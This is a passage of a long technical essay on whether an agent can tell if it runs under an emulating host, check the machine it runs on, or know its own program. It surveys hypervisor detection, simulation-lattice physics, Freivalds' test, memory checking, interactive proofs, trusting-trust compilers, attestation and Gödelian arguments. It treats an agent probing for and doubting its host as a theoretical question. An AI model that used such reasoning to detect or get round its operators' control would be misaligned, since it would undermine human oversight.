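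Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues concluded in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* (2007) that it is "fundamentally infeasible", as well as impractical, to build a "transparent" hypervisor, meaning one that a guest could not distinguish from real hardware even if it actively looked for differences. They assumed that the hypervisor hides itself only passively and never alters the guest's code to disable a test.

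Their main reason is that engineers build hypervisors to run ordinary software quickly. That software works despite many small differences between virtual and real hardware, so engineers have little reason to remove them. The hypervisor also uses some of the processor and memory. To hide all this, it would have to get the timing of every operation right relative to every other.

Such accuracy makes emulation very slow. The emulators that Garfinkel and colleagues surveyed ran about 10 times slower than real hardware when they reproduced only its logical behaviour. Cycle-accurate simulators, which also reproduce how many clock cycles everything takes, ran about 25,000 times slower. At these rates, an hour of guest time takes ten hours with the first kind and nearly three years with the second. The figures describe software from 2007 or earlier and would differ for other machines, but the gap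 is large enough to support the comparison.

A host can hide emulation delays from an isolated guest by slowing the guest's clocks to match. This fails once the guest is on a network, because almost any message from outside can serve as a clock. More accurate emulation makes the problem worse, because the host takes longer to run each guest step and the guest's clock falls further behind real time. Garfinkel and colleagues therefore call cycle-accurate simulation a dead end for any system with a network connection.

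The identical-trace argument requires the host to control inputs like the network. The host could regain that control by simulating everyone at the other end of the network, or by emulating a machine at least 25,000 times slower than itself so that it can keep up with the outside world. Neither would have suited a company that wanted to run its customers' software in 2007, but both are possible in principle, so "fundamentally" is a bit too strong. The paper does establish that a host can't give its guest fast, modern hardware, connect it to an outside world whose timing the host doesn't control, and stay hidden.

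They also doubted that hiding the hypervisor was worthwhile, because businesses were moving their ordinary work onto virtual machines, and a malicious program that did not run on one would miss many of its targets. By the same reasoning, detecting a hypervisor reveals very little about who is running the program or why.

### Looking for a grid in nature

People who wonder whether our own universe is a simulation also have to guess how a simulated universe would differ from an unsimulated one, because nobody knows what the unsimulated one would look like. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible physical signs of technology elsewhere, lists three kinds of evidence: limits imposed by a finite computational grid, "glitches" or rounding errors in the laws of physics, and shortcuts that save computing resources.

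The most detailed proposal concerns the grid on which a universe might be simulated. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, started from the simulations that physicists already run to calculate how the strong nuclear force behaves. These replace continuous space and time with a lattice of points. The simulated regions are only a few femtometres across (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a proton), with points a fraction of a femtometre apart. The computation required grows roughly as L⁵/b⁶, where L is the width of the region and b is the spacing. Halving the spacing therefore takes about 64 times as much computation, so anyone simulating a universe would have a strong incentive to use a coarse lattice.

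Beane and colleagues then assumed that our universe is an early simulation of this type, which runs on a classical computer and uses a cubic lattice. They also assumed that it represents matter with the unimproved Wilson action, the available method that takes the least computation. These assumptions let them calculate how the lattice would affect measurable quantities.

A lattice would slightly change the magnetism of the electron and of the muon, a particle similar to the electron but about 200 times heavier. The change is proportional to the particle's mass multiplied by the lattice spacing, so it is larger for the muon. The lattice would also create discrepancies between different ways of measuring the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. Measurements of each effect put an upper limit on the lattice spacing, b. Physicists usually state this limit as an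 energy, 1/b, so a higher energy means a finer lattice.

| Measurement | Lower limit on 1/b (GeV) | Upper limit on spacing (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetism of the muon | about 4 × 10⁷ | about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Two determinations of the fine-structure constant | about 4 × 10⁸ | about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Highest-energy cosmic rays | about 10¹¹ | about 10⁻²⁷ |

The tightest limit on the lattice spacing, b, comes from cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach Earth from space. In quantum mechanics, a particle with more momentum has a shorter wavelength. A lattice can't represent a wave much shorter than the distance between its points, so it limits a particle's energy to about 1/b. Detectors have recorded cosmic rays with energies up to about 10¹¹ GeV, so the spacing is at most about 10⁻²⁷ metres. This is still around a hundred million times the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect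 quantum effects on gravity to matter.

The number of cosmic rays falls off steeply near this energy. Physicists attribute this to such fast particles losing energy when they collide with the faint radiation left over from the early universe. If the lattice were responsible instead, the most energetic rays would arrive unevenly across the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. This is because a particle moving along an edge of a cubic lattice behaves slightly differently from one moving diagonally, and the difference grows with energy. With a finer lattice, the collisions would remove the fastest particles before the pattern became visible.

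In 2012, the measured magnetism of the muon differed from the theoretical value by about 3.6 standard deviations. A lattice with a spacing of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ metres would have explained this anomaly. But the other two measurements rule out a lattice that coarse, at least in this model, so most of the difference must have had another cause.

Nobody has found a lattice. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, cited by Neukart and colleagues, reports that physicists have looked for signs that natural laws proceed step by step, like computer code, and found none. She adds that attempts to reproduce those laws with an algorithm usually conflict with the symmetries of Einstein's theories of relativity.

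How much this tells us depends on the assumptions. Physicists routinely add correction terms that cancel the largest errors a lattice causes, and Beane and colleagues admit that probably only the very earliest universe simulations would lack them. These corrections weaken the first two limits considerably. The remaining effects are tiny. For example, with 1/b at 10⁸ GeV, the lattice would shift the energy levels of a hydrogen atom by about 10⁻²⁶ electronvolts, far too little to measure. Beane and colleagues also assume that someone will work out how to put gravity and the weak nuclear force on a lattice, which nobody had managed by 2012.

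Beane and colleagues end by arguing more generally that the simulated can always, in principle, discover simulators with finite resources, because the lattice spacing can't be zero. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the simulators might not use a spatial lattice at all. If they do, its effects could be too small for any instrument the inhabitants could build, and a bounded agent can't improve its instruments forever. The inhabitants would also need some reason to think that an unsimulated universe would be smooth. A cubic pattern in the cosmic rays would be good evidence that space has a preferred set of directions, but an unsimulated universe might have those too. Beane and colleagues themselves mention other theories in which nature has a preferred direction.

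The search for rounding errors has the same problem. Beane and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the cosmological constant, the small number associated with the accelerating expansion of the universe, might be a zero entered with too little precision. They note that nobody can currently test this. Wolpert concludes that such experiments give partial answers at best, because each one assumes something specific about the host, such as that it is digital or that its code has bugs.

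### Encrypted hosts and Rice's theorem

Encryption can make a simulation unreadable to the people who run it, but Wolpert points out that the inhabitants could not tell an encrypted run from an unencrypted one. Their world would follow the same laws in both.

This limits what a discovery in physics could show about a host. A lattice would be a feature of the rules the host carries out. The host could store and process those rules in any way without leaving a mark on the guest's world, as long as it carried them out correctly.

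Wolpert also applies Rice's theorem to pairs of universes, again allowing environments with infinitely many states. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program specifying a universe's laws, whether a given universe V can simulate that universe. Likewise, no procedure can pick out all the universes that could simulate a given one.

The first of these results is weaker than it sounds. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that sometimes run forever and so don't describe a universe. If V's computer can run every Turing machine, Wolpert's simulation lemma implies that V can simulate every universe with computable laws. The only undecidable part is whether a given program describes such a universe, which depends on whether it always halts. That is an old problem and has little to do with simulation.

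These results concern whether one universe *could* simulate another, but an agent wondering about its own host wants to know whether something *is* running it. Wolpert infers from his result about self-simulations that we can never be sure we are not in a self-simulation that will eventually stop being accurate. That result rules out a general method, but the inhabitants of a particular universe might still be able to settle the question for their own case. The identical-trace argument gives a better reason for doubt and does not depend on undecidability.

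### What a test can change

If an agent runs a test and gets result r, the identical-trace argument implies that

P(r | faithful host) = P(r | no host).

The result therefore gives the agent no evidence about whether it is running on a native machine or being emulated by a faithful host. An unfaithful host might reveal the emulation, because it may make errors that a native machine would not.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent starts out 50% confident that it has no host, 25% confident that it has a faithful one, and 25% confident that it has an unfaithful one. It runs a test that exposes an unfaithful host 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the probability of an unfaithful host falls to about 6%, while the probability of no host rises to about 63% and that of a faithful host to about 31%. The clean result makes a host less likely overall, even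 though it makes a faithful host more likely. The odds between no host and a faithful one stay at 2 to 1 no matter how many tests the agent runs.

The agent could change those odds only with an argument that does not depend on any test result. Faizal and colleagues offered such an argument, claiming that undecidability makes a simulated universe logically impossible, but the argument fails.

A positive result is more informative than a negative one, but it isn't conclusive. It shows that the agent's trace differs from the one it expected, which could happen because a memory chip failed or a physicist miscalculated. Even a message announcing the host's existence could be a prank in a world with no host. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the anomaly is with a host than without one.

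The test's verdict may also be unreliable, because a test can expose an interfering host only if the host leaves the test alone. Wilson and colleagues describe a host that copies the guest into its scrap area and runs the copy ahead with different contents on its tape, until it finds contents that lead the guest to accept that nothing is wrong. The host then writes those contents onto the guest's real tape, and the guest follows its own rules faithfully to the wrong conclusion. This works if such contents exist and the guest is certain to reach a verdict in finite time. If the host can alter n bits, it may have to try 2ⁿ versions, but the guest's clock advances only one step in the meantime.

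## Can an agent check the machine it runs on?

An agent that can't tell whether it has a host might still try to check whether the machine it runs on works correctly. Computer scientists have long studied the similar problem of how people can check computers they don't trust. Some of their methods let a small, slow machine check a large, fast one almost perfectly, but most check only the result, not the machine that produced it.

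If a computer outputs 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, one multiplication confirms the answer. The multiplication doesn't show whether the computer calculated the factors or looked them up in a table, and it doesn't guarantee that the next answer will be right.

### A random test for matrix products

Products of matrices are harder to check than factors. Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, and checking the result by redoing the work takes just as many. In 1979 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster test, which *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) sets out step by step. To test whether A × B = C, the checker sets each entry of a vector r to 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C × r. The checker never has to calculate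 A × B, only three products of a matrix and a vector, which take about n² multiplications each.

Let A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[1,0],[1,1]]. The correct product AB is [[3,2],[7,4]]. Suppose a machine returns C = [[3,2],[7,5]] instead. The coin tosses produce one of four equally likely vectors.

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | Pass |
| (1,0) | (3,7) | (3,7) | Pass |
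| (0,1) | (2,4) | (2,5) | Error found |
| (1,1) | (5,11) | (5,12) | Error found |

A correct product always passes. Each round catches an incorrect product half the time, so its chance of passing 20 independent rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

The test does at least this well for matrices of any size. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a non-zero entry in some row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of D × r is zero. Whatever the other coins show, changing the jth coin from 0 to 1 changes the ith entry of D × r by exactly that non-zero amount, so the ith entry can't be zero for both values of the coin. One round therefore misses the error at most half the time. For n = 10,000, the ordinary method takes 10¹² multiplications and 20 rounds of the test take about 6 × 10⁹, roughly 170 times fewer.

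How much time the test saves depends on the task. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a scheme for delegating a language model's calculations to an untrusted machine, notes that the test saves no time when the task is to multiply a matrix by a single vector, because checking the result takes about as long as computing it.

If the host chooses the vector and always picks (1,0), the false product passes all 20 rounds. A host that only knows the vector in advance can also make a false product pass by choosing a suitable error. For example, if it knows that r will be (1,1), it can return [[3,2],[8,3]], whose two wrong entries cancel out.

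Any fixed set of sums has this weakness, even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Ji and colleagues describe an older method that checks a product by its row and column totals. If a memory fault turns [[5,6],[7,6]] into [[6,5],[6,7]] by swapping the columns, all four totals stay the same. They suggest replacing the coin tosses in Freivalds's test with random numbers from a bell curve. In exact arithmetic, the test then has zero probability of missing any given error. But this assumes that the error doesn't depend on the vector, so it doesn't protect against a host that sees the vector first.

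A fast test that used no randomness would remove the problem, because it would be right about every C even if the host knew how it worked. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) reports that researchers had cut the number of coin tosses from n to about log₂ n but had not found a comparably fast test without randomness. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) still treats whether such a test exists as an open question.

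### Checking programs and memory

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, turned this kind of test into a general method. A program checker for a problem receives a program P, an input I and a confidence level k. It may run P on other inputs too, and it must meet two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.
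- If P is wrong on I, the checker outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

If program P is right on input I but wrong on some other input, the checker may give either output. Kompella and Adleman (1991) point out in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* that a checker can catch errors from the hardware and operating system as well as the program, because it looks for wrong answers, whatever their cause. To be useful, it must also run much faster than any program that solves the problem.

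Their own checker is for modular exponentiation, which finds the remainder when aᵇ is divided by m and is the calculation behind RSA encryption. The checker relies on the rule that aᵇ × aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ. Suppose a program outputs 4 as the remainder of 3⁵ divided by 7, when the right answer is 5. The checker picks a random exponent, say 2, and runs the program on 3² and 3⁷. The program correctly outputs 2 and 3. But 4 × 2 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, not 3, so at least one of the three answers is wrong.

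A program could also be consistently wrong. If it always used 2 as the base instead of 3, its answers would still satisfy the rule. Kompella and Adleman's checker therefore starts with exponents small enough to check directly and works up to larger ones. Its number of multiplications grows with log log b, while the fastest known method of calculating the answer takes about log b. For a 2,048-bit exponent, these are about 11 and 2,048, ignoring constant factors.

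Other checkers work by hiding a coin toss from the program. A research abstract in the grant database Grantome describes a checker for a program that decides whether two networks have the same shape, meaning that relabelling the points of one gives the other. If the program answers yes and supplies the relabelling, the checker tries it. If the program answers no, the checker tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the shuffled network has the same shape as the first. If the two networks differ, a correct program's answer always reveals which one the coin picked. If they have the same shape, the shuffled network contains no clue about the coin, so the program's answer matches the toss only half the time.

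A checker also needs somewhere to keep its data. Blum, Evans and colleagues considered a checker with a small reliable memory and a large one that an adversary controls (*Checking the correctness of memories*, 1991). The checker must detect when the large memory returns anything other than the last value stored at the requested location. Attaching a secret code to each value isn't enough, because the adversary could return an old value with its matching code.

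One solution is a Merkle tree. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short string, typically 256 bits, such that finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible. The checker hashes every block of data, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. It keeps the root in its reliable memory and can leave all the other hashes in the unreliable memory. To read a block, it fetches the neighbouring hashes, recalculates the path from the block to the root, and compares the result with the stored root. An old value fails this check because every change to the data changes the root. With 2³⁰ blocks, about a billion, the path has 30 levels, so the checker can protect the whole memory with a 32-byte root and a little working space.

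*Offline Authentication of Untrusted Storage*, by Clarke, Gassend and colleagues, contrasts this with offline checking, which tests a long series of operations at once. An offline checker may detect an error only after the agent has acted on it.

The Merkle tree needs so little reliable memory because it assumes that the adversary can't break the hash function. *Quantum Online Memory Checking* (van Dam and Yuan, 2010) cites a proof that, without an assumption of this kind, the bits of reliable memory multiplied by the bits exchanged per request must grow at least in proportion to the size of the memory being checked. For a billion bits of data and 1,000 bits per request, that means on the order of a million reliable bits.

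Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa proved in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead* that, even with cryptography, a checker's extra work per request must grow roughly with the logarithm of the memory's size. The checker also needs some reliable memory, because otherwise the adversary could restore everything to an earlier state without leaving a record. Blum and colleagues proved that a checker for n entries needs at least about log n reliable bits, which is about 30 for a billion entries.

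### Weak verifiers and strong provers

A program checker assumes that the program gives a fixed answer to each question, but a machine that keeps a record of earlier questions could adapt its answers to them. Interactive proofs allow for this. A weak machine, the verifier, exchanges messages with a powerful one, the prover, and must reject false claims with high probability whatever strategy the prover follows.

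The sum-check protocol is the basis of many interactive proofs. For example, the values of g(x, y) = x + 2xy for the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1 add up to 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, but suppose the prover reports 5. The prover and the verifier both keep only remainders after division by the prime 101.

1. The verifier requests the formula in x that results from adding up over y alone. The correct formula is 4x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. To match the reported total, the prover has to send a false formula, such as 5x.
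2. The verifier picks a random value of x from 0 to 100, say 7. The false formula gives 35, so the prover now has to defend the claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 35. The true sum is 28.
3. The verifier requests the formula for g(7, y). The correct one is 7 + 14y, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 28, so the prover has to send another false one, such as 7 + 21y.
4. The verifier picks a random value of y, say 3, and works out g(7, 3) for itself. It gets 49, but the prover's formula gives 70, so it rejects the claim.

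The prover escapes detection only if its false formula and the correct one give the same value at a random number. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the chance is at most 1 in 101 per round, and a larger prime makes it negligible. The method becomes useful with more variables. With 100, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds.

The prover must send its formula before it learns which number the verifier will pick. If it had known that the verifier would pick 7, it could have sent 86 + 35x in the first step. When only remainders are kept, this formula fits the false total of 5 and gives the correct value of 28 at x = 7, so the prover could have answered every later step correctly.

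According to *Lecture Notes 22*, Carsten Lund and three colleagues announced interactive proofs for a large class of counting problems on 13 December 1989, and Adi Shamir announced the full result on 26 December. *IP = PSPACE* (Mittmann, 2006) explains Shamir's theorem that the claims a verifier can check in polynomial time, using randomness and interaction, are exactly those a machine can settle with polynomial memory. (Polynomial means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) Settling them may take exponential time, so the prover can have far more computing power than the verifier. The theorem also implies that even an oracle machine that could solve the halting problem could not use such a proof to convey its answers reliably to an ordinary verifier.

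The prover in Shamir's protocol may need an infeasible amount of time even for easy problems. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017, the full version of a 2008 paper) gives a protocol in which the prover's work is only polynomial in the size of the original computation. The verifier's time is close to proportional to the length of the input, multiplied by a factor that depends on the computation's depth. Depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, however many processors are available. The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

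This works well for tasks that split into many parallel parts, but much less well for a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. The depth of such a chain is close to its length, so the verifier saves little or no work.

In *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, Walfish and Blumberg survey methods that avoid this restriction, often by using cryptography. In one family of methods, the prover records a transcript of the whole computation, essentially its trace, and encodes it so that an error anywhere shows up in many places. The prover then commits to the encoded version before learning which parts the verifier will inspect, because otherwise it could arrange its answers to fit those choices. In theory, a verifier that inspects just three randomly chosen bits has a reasonable chance of catching a false transcript, and repeating the check makes it very unlikely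 that a false one will pass.

### Checking a quantum computer

A quantum computer is harder to check, because an ordinary (classical) computer may not be able to repeat the calculation in a feasible time and can't read its quantum states. In 2004 Daniel Gottesman asked whether a classical computer could verify a quantum one. Partial solutions gave the verifier a small quantum computer, or used two provers (the quantum computers being checked) that couldn't communicate. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) then gave a method that needs only a classical verifier and one prover.

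Her protocol first translates the yes-or-no question into one about the energy of a group of qubits, or quantum bits. Some state of the qubits has low energy exactly when the answer is yes. Measuring each qubit in either the standard basis or the Hadamard basis gives an estimate of the energy. The verifier can't make these measurements, so it has to make the prover carry them out properly.

For a Hadamard measurement, the verifier sends the prover two functions, f₀ and f₁, that have the same set of outputs. Every output y comes from one input x₀ to f₀ and one input x₁ to f₁. Finding such a pair is infeasible without a secret "trapdoor" that only the verifier has.

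1. The prover combines its qubit with a superposition of all the possible inputs, measures the output, and sends the result y. If the qubit started as α₀|0⟩ + α₁|1⟩, the combined state is now α₀|0⟩|x₀⟩ + α₁|1⟩|x₁⟩.
2. The verifier chooses at random between a test and a measurement.
3. In a test, the prover must return a bit b and an input x for which f_b(x) = y. This checks that it committed to a state of the right form.
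4. In a measurement, the prover measures everything in the Hadamard basis and returns a bit b′ and a string d. The verifier uses the trapdoor to find x₀ and x₁, and decodes the result as b′ ⊕ d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁). Here ⊕ adds bits without carrying, and the dot records whether the two strings share an odd or even number of 1s.

For a standard measurement, the verifier sends a pair of functions with no outputs in common, so y already reveals the bit. The prover can't tell which type of pair it has received, so it can't prepare a different state to suit each measurement.

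All this depends on the assumption that quantum computers can't efficiently solve a problem called learning with errors. The problem is to recover a secret list of numbers from many linear equations whose results each contain a small random error. Nobody has proved that this is hard. *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) describes the same guarantee, which requires an exchange of four messages and holds against any efficient quantum prover if the assumption is true. A host that ran the verifier could read the trapdoor from the verifier's memory, so it wouldn't need to solve the problem.

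### Compilers that hide their own changes

The checker's own software may also be unsafe. Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that reading a program's source code can't rule this out. A program called a compiler translates the source code people write into machine code, and many compilers compile their own source code.

Thompson changed a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source could have noticed this, so he added a second change, which recognised when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both changes into the new copy. It reproduced them the way a self-printing program reproduces its own text. After compiling the altered source and installing the result, he could delete both changes from the source. The clean source would still produce an altered compiler, because an altered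 compiler was compiling it.

Thompson had read about this possibility in an Air Force report on an early operating system, Multics. The report was presumably the 1974 evaluation of Multics by Paul Karger and Roger Schell, which *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) cites. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that someone could plant a similar change below the compiler, even in microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

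Wheeler (2009) developed a partial answer in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Suppose we suspect a compiler but have its source and a second compiler from an unrelated team. We compile the suspect's source with the second compiler. The resulting program should behave as the suspect is supposed to, although its machine code will usually differ because a different compiler produced it. We then use that program to compile the same source again. If the suspect is what its source describes, this second result should match the suspect's machine code bit for bit. A hidden change of Thompson's kind would show up as a difference.

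The comparison requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same source. The second compiler can be slow and imperfect, as long as it translates the suspect compiler's source correctly and doesn't contain a matching hidden change. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source, so someone still has to read the source to find problems written openly in it, such as a secret password.

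An emulated agent's host might run both compilers and the comparison. Using unrelated compilers then gives no protection, because the host could alter the result directly. Walfish and Blumberg make a similar objection to repeating a calculation on several rented computers. Repetition is useful only if the computers don't fail together, and rented machines often share the same hardware and software.

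### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation comes closest to checking the machine itself. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip and publishes a way to verify signatures made with it. When the computer starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it, and the chip records these hashes. A remote customer sends a fresh random number, which prevents the computer from reusing an old reply, and the chip signs and returns the number and the hashes. The customer can then compare the hashes with those of the software that should be running.

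Nothing measures the chip, its key or the first code to run, which together form the first link in this chain. The customer has to trust that the manufacturer made them properly and that nobody has copied the key. Walfish and Blumberg therefore class attestation among the methods that assume the hardware or hypervisor works. Even when that assumption holds, a matching hash shows which program was loaded but not whether it has bugs. In 2025, security researchers reported that operators with physical control of a server could defeat the attestation of several widely used processors.

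An agent could request such a report about its own machine, but it would receive the report as an input. It would then have to check the signature with its own program, which the host runs.

### When the host runs the checker too

Every method so far has a trusted core, a part that must work because nothing in the procedure checks it. Each also needs some limit on the untrusted machine's information or abilities. Usually the checker's random choices must be hidden from the machine and outside its control, although Merkle trees and diverse double-compiling don't use random choices.

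| Method | Trusted core | Limit on the untrusted machine |
|---|---|---|
| Freivalds's test | A few small multiplications and a comparison | Can't know the vector before it returns the product |
| Merkle tree | The stored root and the hash calculations | Can't find two inputs with the same hash |
| Interactive proof | The verifier's arithmetic | Can't know the random choices before it answers |
| Mahadev's protocol | The verifier's arithmetic and its secrets | Can't solve learning with errors |
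| Diverse double-compiling | The second compiler, the comparison and the machine that runs them | Can't plant a matching change in both compilers |
| Attestation | The chip, its key and the first code to run | Can't copy the key or alter the chip |

A host that emulates the whole agent also runs its trusted core. The host can replace the vector in Freivalds's test with (1,0), or change the verdict from "error found" to "pass". A second check on the first would not help, because the host would run that too. Even setting aside the limits on what an agent can prove about its own reasoning, a proof that the checking program is correct would not help either, because it covers only what the program does when a machine runs it properly.

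Fully homomorphic encryption would let a host run the agent without being able to read its random vector, but the host could still tamper with the vector. If it knows where the vector is stored, it can encrypt its own 1 and 0 and put them in the vector's place. To detect this, somebody with the key would need to check the computation on a machine outside the host's control.

The agent can conclude only that, if its core ran as designed and the vectors were random, a wrong product had at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds. This conditional is a theorem, so it holds whatever the host does. But the agent can't tell from its trace whether the conditions were met, because an interfering host can produce the same record of a successful check that a native machine would.

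If the host is faithful, the condition holds, so the agent can use Freivalds's test or an interactive proof to check a remote computer as well as a native agent could.

The tests can also detect accidental faults in the agent's own machine. Such faults are common on large computers. Ji and colleagues cite a supercomputer with 131,072 processors that had an error in its fast memory every four to six hours. These faults don't depend on the random vectors, so a wrong product can pass only if the vectors don't expose the error or another fault corrupts the check so that it passes.

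An agent can also use repeated checks to estimate how reliable the machine is. If faults are independent and 1,000 products in a row are correct, the fault rate is probably below about 0.3% per product, since a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. This estimate assumes that the machine is no more reliable when the agent is checking it than at other times. That is reasonable for a worn memory chip, but a host could interfere only when the agent isn't checking.

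## Can an agent know which program it is?

An agent that can't check its machine can still compute the text of its own program, using Kleene's recursion theorem. It is harder for the agent to know that its machine is running that program.

A program can contain any text, including another program's. If an agent keeps a file labelled "my program" and its host replaces the contents with a slightly different program, the agent will reason about the wrong program. An agent that computes its own text by Kleene's method doesn't need such a file, but it relies on a quoted passage in its memory, which a host can also edit. The same mismatch can arise without a host. The source code of Thompson's altered compiler didn't contain the alteration, so it described a different program from the one the machine was running.

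If the agent remembers some of its earlier states and inputs, it can test a program text by running it on those inputs and comparing the results with the states it remembers. A mismatch shows that something is wrong with the text, the memory or the machine. A match is weaker evidence, because infinitely many programs would have produced the same states so far. For example, if Turing's alternating machine had an extra rule that applied only when it scanned a 7, its trace would stay the same until somebody wrote a 7 on the tape.

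### Lucas's argument and Benacerraf's reply

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's first theorem to argue that minds are not machines. He claimed that for any consistent machine that can do basic arithmetic, he could see the truth of a sentence that the machine couldn't prove.

Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, replied that Lucas would need to know that the machine was consistent, because otherwise its Gödel sentence might be false. Lucas would also need to know the machine's program, and not just the theorems it prints, because he has to construct the sentence from the program's text.

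Benacerraf then rebuilt the argument more carefully. Let W be the set of sentences that some program can prove, and let S be everything that follows logically from what Benacerraf can prove. He assumed that he can prove only truths, and derived a contradiction from three claims:

- He can prove that W includes basic arithmetic.
- He can prove that everything in W is also in S.
- Everything in S is also in W.

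If he can prove the second claim, he can prove that W is consistent, because S contains only truths. By the third claim, W then includes the statement that W is consistent. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent system with basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

At least one of the three claims must therefore be false. Lucas rejected the third, which implies that he is no more powerful than a machine. Benacerraf pointed out that one of the others could be false instead, because his program might be too complicated for him to identify. He concluded that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one".

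The result also applies to copies. Suppose a host let an agent read the program of a second guest, and that program was the same as the agent's own. The agent still couldn't prove both that this program included basic arithmetic and that it proved only what the agent itself could prove. This holds even if the agent doesn't know that the second guest is its copy.

In his rejoinder, *Satan stultified*, Lucas (2003) granted that the argument needs philosophical as well as mathematical premises. Benacerraf also had doubts about his own version, because the assumption that he can prove only truths leads to a contradiction by itself. If he could prove the sentence "I cannot prove this sentence," it would be true, so he couldn't prove it. He therefore can't prove it. But that is what the sentence states, so he has just proved it.

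Wolfgang Schwarz uses a similar puzzle, the Knower paradox, to question whether we can reason coherently about our own mathematical knowledge. If we can't, Lucas's argument fails for a reason that has nothing to do with machines. Logicians usually avoid the paradox by treating "the agent knows that" as an operator attached to a sentence, like "not", which prevents a sentence from directly denying that the agent knows that same sentence.

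### Three claims about being a machine

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt studied Benacerraf's suggestion in a formal system called epistemic arithmetic. It adds to ordinary arithmetic an operator K, where Kφ means that the agent knows φ, and makes four assumptions:

- The agent knows every logical truth.
- If it knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, it knows ψ.
- If it knows φ, then φ is true.
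- If it knows φ, it knows that it knows φ.

The agent also knows the axioms of arithmetic and all four assumptions, so it knows that everything it knows is true.

Let Wₑ be the set of sentences that program number e lists. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) follows Reinhardt in distinguishing three claims.

| Mechanistic thesis | Formula | Meaning | Consistent with epistemic arithmetic? |
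|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | ∃e (K = Wₑ) | Some program lists exactly what the agent knows | Yes |
| Strong | K ∃e (K = Wₑ) | The agent knows that some program does this | Yes |
| Super strong | ∃e K (K = Wₑ) | There is a particular program that the agent knows does this | No |

The strong and super strong theses differ only in the order of "the agent knows" and "there is a program". Similarly, a person can know that some ticket will win a lottery without knowing which one.

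Reinhardt stated both theses for one formula at a time. Let φ be a formula about a number x, such as "the xth Turing machine never halts", and let Wₑ now be the set of numbers that program e lists. The strong thesis is

K ∃e ∀x (Kφ ↔ x ∈ Wₑ),

and the super strong thesis is

∃e K ∀x (Kφ ↔ x ∈ Wₑ).

Gödel's second theorem explains why the super strong thesis fails. The agent knows that 0 = 1 is false and that everything it knows is true, so it can infer that it doesn't know 0 = 1. If it also knows that program e lists exactly what it knows, it can infer that e never lists 0 = 1 and is therefore consistent. Program e would then list the statement that e is consistent, which the theorem rules out.

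*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) gives a short proof that doesn't rely on the second theorem. Let G be a sentence stating that program e never lists G.

1. Suppose e lists G. Then the agent knows G, so G is true, so e never lists G. This is a contradiction, so e never lists G.
2. That is what G states, so G is true.
3. The agent can repeat steps 1 and 2 for itself, because it knows that e lists exactly what it knows and that everything it knows is true. It therefore knows G.
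4. Since e lists everything the agent knows, e lists G, which contradicts step 1.

Only step 3 requires the agent to *know* that it is truthful. If the agent is truthful but doesn't know that it is, the argument stops at step 2, and G is a truth the agent doesn't know.

Reinhardt conjectured that the strong thesis was consistent, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000 in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*. Roughly, he split the agent's knowledge into levels labelled by ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite, and showed that the levels could collapse into one. His agent knows that everything it knows is true and that it is some machine, but it doesn't know which machine it is.

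Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, uses Rice's theorem to explain why knowing that it is some machine doesn't help an agent find out which one. No procedure can pick out all the programs that list exactly what the agent knows. The agent can still have one such program, which Kleene's method can supply, and lacks only a proof that the program is its own.

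### A machine that knows its own code

Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, built an agent that has a proof of which program it is, but he dropped the requirement that the agent know it is truthful.

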